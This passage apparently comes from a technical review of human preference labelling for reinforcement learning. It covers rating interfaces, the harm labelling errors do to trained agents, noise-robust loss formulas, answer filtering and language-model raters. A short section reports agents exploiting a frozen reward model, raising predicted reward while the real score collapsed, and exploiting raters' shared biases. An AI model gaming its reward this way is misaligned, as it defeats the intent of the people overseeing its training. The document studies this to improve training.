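The experiment compared two whole packages, so it can't show the separate effects of the keyframes, the charts, the order of the pairs or the messages. The messages are a particular problem because they gave people feedback on the same measure that the researchers used to compare the groups. Someone who knows that old pairs come back and has just been reminded to pay attention may try harder to repeat earlier answers.

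The order of the pairs may also have made the consistency test easier for FARPLS users. The program picked each repeat at random from the pairs the person had already judged, so early pairs had more chances to come back. If each of those pairs was equally likely to return, about 3.5 of the ten repeats came from the first 15 pairs on average. In FARPLS, the first pairs were chosen to differ widely, which probably made them easier to judge the same way twice. With plain video, the order was random.

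Lyu and colleagues suggest separately testing each part of their method for choosing pairs. The keyframe buttons should also be tested separately, with randomly ordered pairs and no messages. They are also the aid most likely to help raters see more without suggesting what to prefer.

### Ranking many clips at once

Ranking eight clips two at a time can take many comparisons, because they form 28 pairs. Jonell and colleagues instead had people play eight videos on one page and score each from 0 to 100 with its own slider. The ten-second videos showed an animated character gesturing as it spoke. Each slider had a different colour, which framed its video during playback, so people didn't have to remember which slider belonged to which video.

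A page took 176 seconds on average. In a separate study with similar videos, people took about 32 seconds per pair. At that rate, all 28 pairs would take 896 seconds, five times as long as the page.

Five times probably overstates the page's speed advantage. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, a program can infer that they prefer A to C without asking. When answers contain no errors, 16 well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort any eight clips. These would take 512 seconds, about three times as long as the page takes.

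Speed didn't seem to change the findings much. Jonell and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier study that used pairs. In 23 of 28 tests, the results of the two studies matched on whether two ways of generating gestures differed significantly, and in the other five, people's preferences leaned the same way. However, most participants mentioned that rating eight videos with the same soundtrack was repetitive.

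In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) and *Improving through Interaction* (2026), participants clicked on boxes to watch robot movements, then dragged the boxes into order from worst to best. They could save one movement as a "Favorite" and refer back to it in later rounds. The saved movement gives people a fixed standard, which might help with the drift that can affect ratings of single clips.

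Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, put 2,000 still images of a simulated robot on one screen. Each image is a dot on a map, and similar images lie close together. The user points at dots to see the images, draws lines around groups of dots and ranks the groups. The program assumes that every image in a higher group ranks above every image in a lower one, so ranking two groups of 50 produces 2,500 comparisons.

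The table shows how long each method took to match the best result from comparing one pair at a time.

| Task | One pair at a time | Ranking groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, hold the arm near a point | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 2.5 |
| Half-Cheetah, stand on its head | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 6.9 |

These totals come from simulated people. The researchers based the time for ranking groups on a few rounds with a real person, and assumed three seconds for each comparison of two images, the lower end of the 2017 range for clips. If people needed only 1.5 seconds to compare two still images, the ratios would fall to 1.3 and 3.5. But the simulated person who compared single pairs never made a mistake, which favoured that method.

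The display also suits only tasks that people can judge from a still image. A picture shows whether Half-Cheetah is upright, but not how fast it is running.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed a similar display for video clips in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and tested it with ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work. Each person taught Hopper to move right, spending 21 minutes comparing single pairs and 21 minutes comparing groups. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with single pairs. The error rate, judged by the task's reward, was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with single pairs.

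The 86.7% figure is based on training pairs rather than the answers people gave. When someone compares a group of three clips with a group of eight, the program draws eight pairs from that one answer. If the larger group contained four clips on average, people gave about half as many answers as they did with single pairs. A mistaken answer about two groups can also add several wrong pairs to the data.

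Pairs that come from the same answer may also be less useful. In simulations with equal numbers of training pairs, agents did significantly worse with groups that the program selected than with single pairs. They did somewhat better than with single pairs when the simulated user chose groups covering the whole range from bad to good behaviour, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.078). Letting people choose what to compare may therefore matter more than grouping itself.

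The human results weakly support the same conclusion as the larger count. Agents earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with single pairs, and groups produced the better agent for seven of the ten people. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The researchers also used the display themselves to teach Hopper a double backflip. They gave 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or one every 2.0 seconds. The single backflip in 2017 took just under four seconds per comparison. Two other new behaviours took 3.5 and 3.9 seconds per preference, hardly faster than comparing single pairs.

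Participants rated the group display as more useful but harder to use. The participant who trained the best agent with it said it allowed more comparisons at once but was more mentally demanding. Everyone had 30 minutes of training on the two tools before starting. That much training is reasonable for a contractor who will judge thousands of clips, but it is longer than the whole labelling session in many small studies.

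## How much do labelling errors harm the trained agent?

By the estimate above, FARPLS cut the raters' error rate from 12% to 6%, but each answer took longer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much wrong answers harm the agent.

One way to measure the harm is to train one agent on people's answers and another on a synthetic labeller's, then score both on the task's own reward, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In most of the robotics tasks, 700 human answers were about as effective as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On Ant, human answers did better than synthetic ones. In Atari, 5,500 human answers were often about as effective as 3,300 synthetic ones.

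Human answers also had an advantage in Enduro, a racing game, where the agent trained on them outperformed one trained on the game's real score. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely passes another car, but raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one, so the agent could learn before it first succeeded.

Each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average five runs in robotics and three in Atari. Two runs with identical settings can end quite differently, so the pattern across all 15 tasks is more reliable than the result for any one task.

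Short clips alone don't make Qbert impossible to teach. The researchers thought that confusing short clips might explain why human answers failed in this game, but *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used clips of the same length in 2018, again with contractors, and human answers were not clearly worse than synthetic ones in Qbert. Those agents had first learned from recordings of expert play, which helped a great deal in this game.

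### Allowing for a constant error rate

The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula treats a mistake on an obvious pair as almost impossible. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points above another, and a distracted rater presses the wrong key. The formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the penalty is 10, about the same as the total penalty for 14 answers on pairs with equal scores. The program can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the gap between the two clips' scores, even though that gap was correct.

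Treating 10% of answers as random, as Christiano and colleagues did, prevents this. It allows for a 5% error rate on obvious pairs, because half of the random answers will be right by luck. The penalty for the distracted rater's answer is then only 3 and hardly grows if the gap widens, so the program can leave the gap almost unchanged.

Without this allowance, a constant error rate would also distort the learned rewards. If raters get 5% of obvious pairs wrong, the ordinary formula will give a gap of about 2.9 for a pair whose true gap is 10, and about 1.7 for a pair whose true gap is 2. A fall that is five times as bad as a stumble would then look less than twice as bad. With the allowance, the program can recover both gaps if the assumed error rate is right.

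### Adding errors on purpose

The 2018 study reported that its contractors made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time but did not explain how it measured this. Across nine Atari games, agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on synthetic answers in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as well in most of the others.

The researchers measured the harm from random mistakes by making the synthetic labeller give wrong answers at several rates. Only the error rate changes, so this is a cleaner test than comparing people with a program. Error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games but significantly reduced scores in Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer has to get past many dangers between rewards.

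This is probably because points are rare. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 pairs contain any points, and that the correct answer for the other 900 is a tie. If a labeller gets 10% of pairs wrong, and always picks a side when it gets a tied pair wrong, the program receives 90 correct answers about points, 10 reversed answers, and 90 answers that name a winner when neither clip earned any points.

In Enduro, by contrast, the agent earns points continuously, so even very similar clips can differ by a point. The reward model failed to learn many of these small differences, but it learned about important events such as crashes, and the agent played well. Labelling errors on the closest pairs would probably have done little harm.

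### Random errors and shared errors

Random errors partly cancel out because they push the scores in different directions on different pairs. They still cost answers. If a rater gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, the better clip's average lead in votes shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. For closely matched clips, the scatter in the votes stays about the same, so a program needs this many times as many answers to reach the same precision:

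$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

In the 2017 Atari experiments, people had to give about 1.7 times as many answers as the synthetic labeller. This formula gives that ratio at an error rate of 11%, close to the 5% to 10% reported a year later. The match may be a coincidence, since Christiano and colleagues also suspected that uneven schedules had concentrated the answers on a narrow range of situations.

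Errors that raters share don't cancel out. In Pong and Breakout, the 2018 annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same people would only have reinforced these preferences in the agent.

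The annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour. The Enduro raters had also rewarded progress, but there it helped, perhaps because getting closer to a car usually leads to passing it, whereas a promising corridor may lead nowhere.

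Raters can correct such problems if they are still answering when the behaviour appears. When the 2018 researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained new agents on it, the agents in three games found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their real score collapsed. During normal training, such drops were temporary, and the researchers noticed them especially when the answers contained errors.

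### Filtering out suspect answers

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to remove wrong answers automatically. Their filter relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before memorising exceptions. A wrong answer therefore tends to conflict with the reward model's prediction and so receive a large penalty.

If no correct answer has a penalty above $\rho$, the model must give every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The penalty for a wrong answer is then at least

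$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, for example, the model gives correct answers at least an 82% chance and wrong ones at most 18%, so every wrong answer has a penalty of at least 1.7. The program estimates $\rho$ from the answers it treated as correct in the previous update. It adds a safety margin, which narrows during training, and leaves out answers whose penalty is above the resulting threshold. But if the model gives an answer less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, the program reverses the answer and trains on it.

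Such a filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, so the program trains the model to reward unfamiliar situations before anyone answers a question. This also encourages the agent to explore.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on, which has no filter. The table shows averages over five runs with simulated errors. The walker's score is out of 1,000, and the scores for the other two tasks are success rates.

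| Task and number of answers | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Walker, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Button Press, 10,000 | RIME | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

The filter helped most at an error rate of 20%. At 30%, RIME needed more answers. Doubling the number of answers raised its walker score to 741 and its success rate on Button Press to 80%.

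The filter cannot detect an error that most raters share, because the reward model learns the error too. The filter may then discard the few correct answers. It can also discard a correct answer about behaviour the reward model has not yet learned to score. Metcalf and colleagues used a different signal and tried to keep only the pairs that people agreed on, but this also produced worse agents than random selection on two of three tasks.

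Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human raters, the five students who taught Hopper a backflip. The students labelled for both RIME and PEBBLE in the same session. Nearly 40% of their answers conflicted with a backflip reward that experts had written by hand. RIME still did significantly better than PEBBLE and learned to perform consecutive backflips from 100 answers.

Probably fewer than 40% of the answers were random mistakes. By the formula above, 100 answers with a 40% error rate would be worth about four error-free ones, which is hardly enough to teach a backflip. In simulation, RIME failed on the Cheetah task at that error rate even with 10,000 answers. The students were told only that the goal was to train a backflip, so many of the conflicts probably came from close pairs or from different ideas of a good backflip.

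### Simulated habits and real ones

Cheng and colleagues took their simulated raters from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Each simulated rater has one habit, and researchers have measured only some of these habits in people.

| Simulated habit | What the program does | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Making mistakes | Reverses a fixed share of answers at random | Mistake rates of 5% to 10% in Atari, but not whether they are equal on easy and hard pairs |
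| Calling ties | Answers "equal" when the two partial returns are close | Ties in about 13% of comparisons in the HOCALT study |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both clips earn little | Counts of "can't tell", but not for this reason |
| Short-sightedness | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | No direct measurement in comparisons of clips |

The simulated mistakes probably differ from human ones mainly in which pairs they affect. If people make most of their mistakes on close pairs, reversing answers at random exaggerates the harm, because it also reverses answers on obvious pairs.

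The skipping rater doesn't judge a pair when both clips are bad, but the 2017 pendulum instructions told contractors to call such a pair a tie. The number of "can't tell" answers from people therefore doesn't measure how often they skip pairs because both clips are bad.

The short-sighted rater discounts rewards more the further they are from the end of the clip. With a discount of 10% per step, the first step of a 25-step clip would count only 8% as much as the last. Knox and colleagues' raters also paid close attention to where the delivery van ended up, but apparently because they were thinking about what would happen next. Someone who looks ahead could easily appear short-sighted in the data, since both habits give more weight to the final moments.

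In the simulations, calling ties and skipping pairs did not clearly harm PEBBLE. Its walker score fell from 877 to 763 when the simulated rater was short-sighted, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study how B-Pref's errors differ from those of real people.

### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Another approach accepts that people make mistakes and gives their answers a smaller role. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) used comparisons only to decide where a robot should explore. Crowd workers compared single states rather than clips, judging which of two was closer to a goal.

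The program then picked an intermediate target at random, favouring those that seemed closer to the goal and that the robot could probably reach. The robot learned to move by treating wherever it ended up as if it had been the target. A wrong answer could waste time by sending the robot to a useless corner of the room, but the robot would still learn correctly how to get there.

Balsells and colleagues report that their method worked with answers from crowd workers, experts or a synthetic labeller. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 answers from 40 workers over eight hours, and a robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 answers from 22 workers in an hour. Both robots also started with about ten demonstrations. The method suits tasks with a definite end point, but it would not help teach a robot to walk more like a human, where the movement itself is the goal.

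### Language models as raters

Researchers can also replace people with a language model. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to train a simulated four-legged robot. The model received a list of the robot's states at regular intervals instead of clips. It answered separate questions about how well each robot kept to the commanded velocity, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. The researchers asked each question several times and used the majority answer.

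The resulting robots followed the commanded velocity about as well as robots trained on an expert's reward formula, or better, on all four types of terrain. For 100 pairs, Chen and colleagues also compared the model's answers with that formula, either as a whole or split into the three qualities.

| How the program asked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | – | – | – |
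| One prompt, three separate answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, each asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Asking separate, repeated questions gave much better answers about velocity. With only 100 pairs, the gain on stability could be due to chance. The experiment changed both the prompts and the number of repeats, so it can't show which helped. In a separate test, however, agents trained on a single answer per question were nearly as good as agents trained on a majority vote. This suggests that the model makes many of the remaining errors consistently, so a vote cannot remove them.

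Chen and colleagues checked the answers against the expert's formula but report no check against human answers. The formula is a sensible standard here because a simulator can measure velocity, stability and smoothness. No formula exists for a quality such as humanness, and Dong and colleagues' three raters all agreed on only 72% of pairs. To find out whether a language model could replace people in judging such a quality, researchers would need to have both judge the same pairs, then compare how often the model agrees with people and how often people agree with each other.
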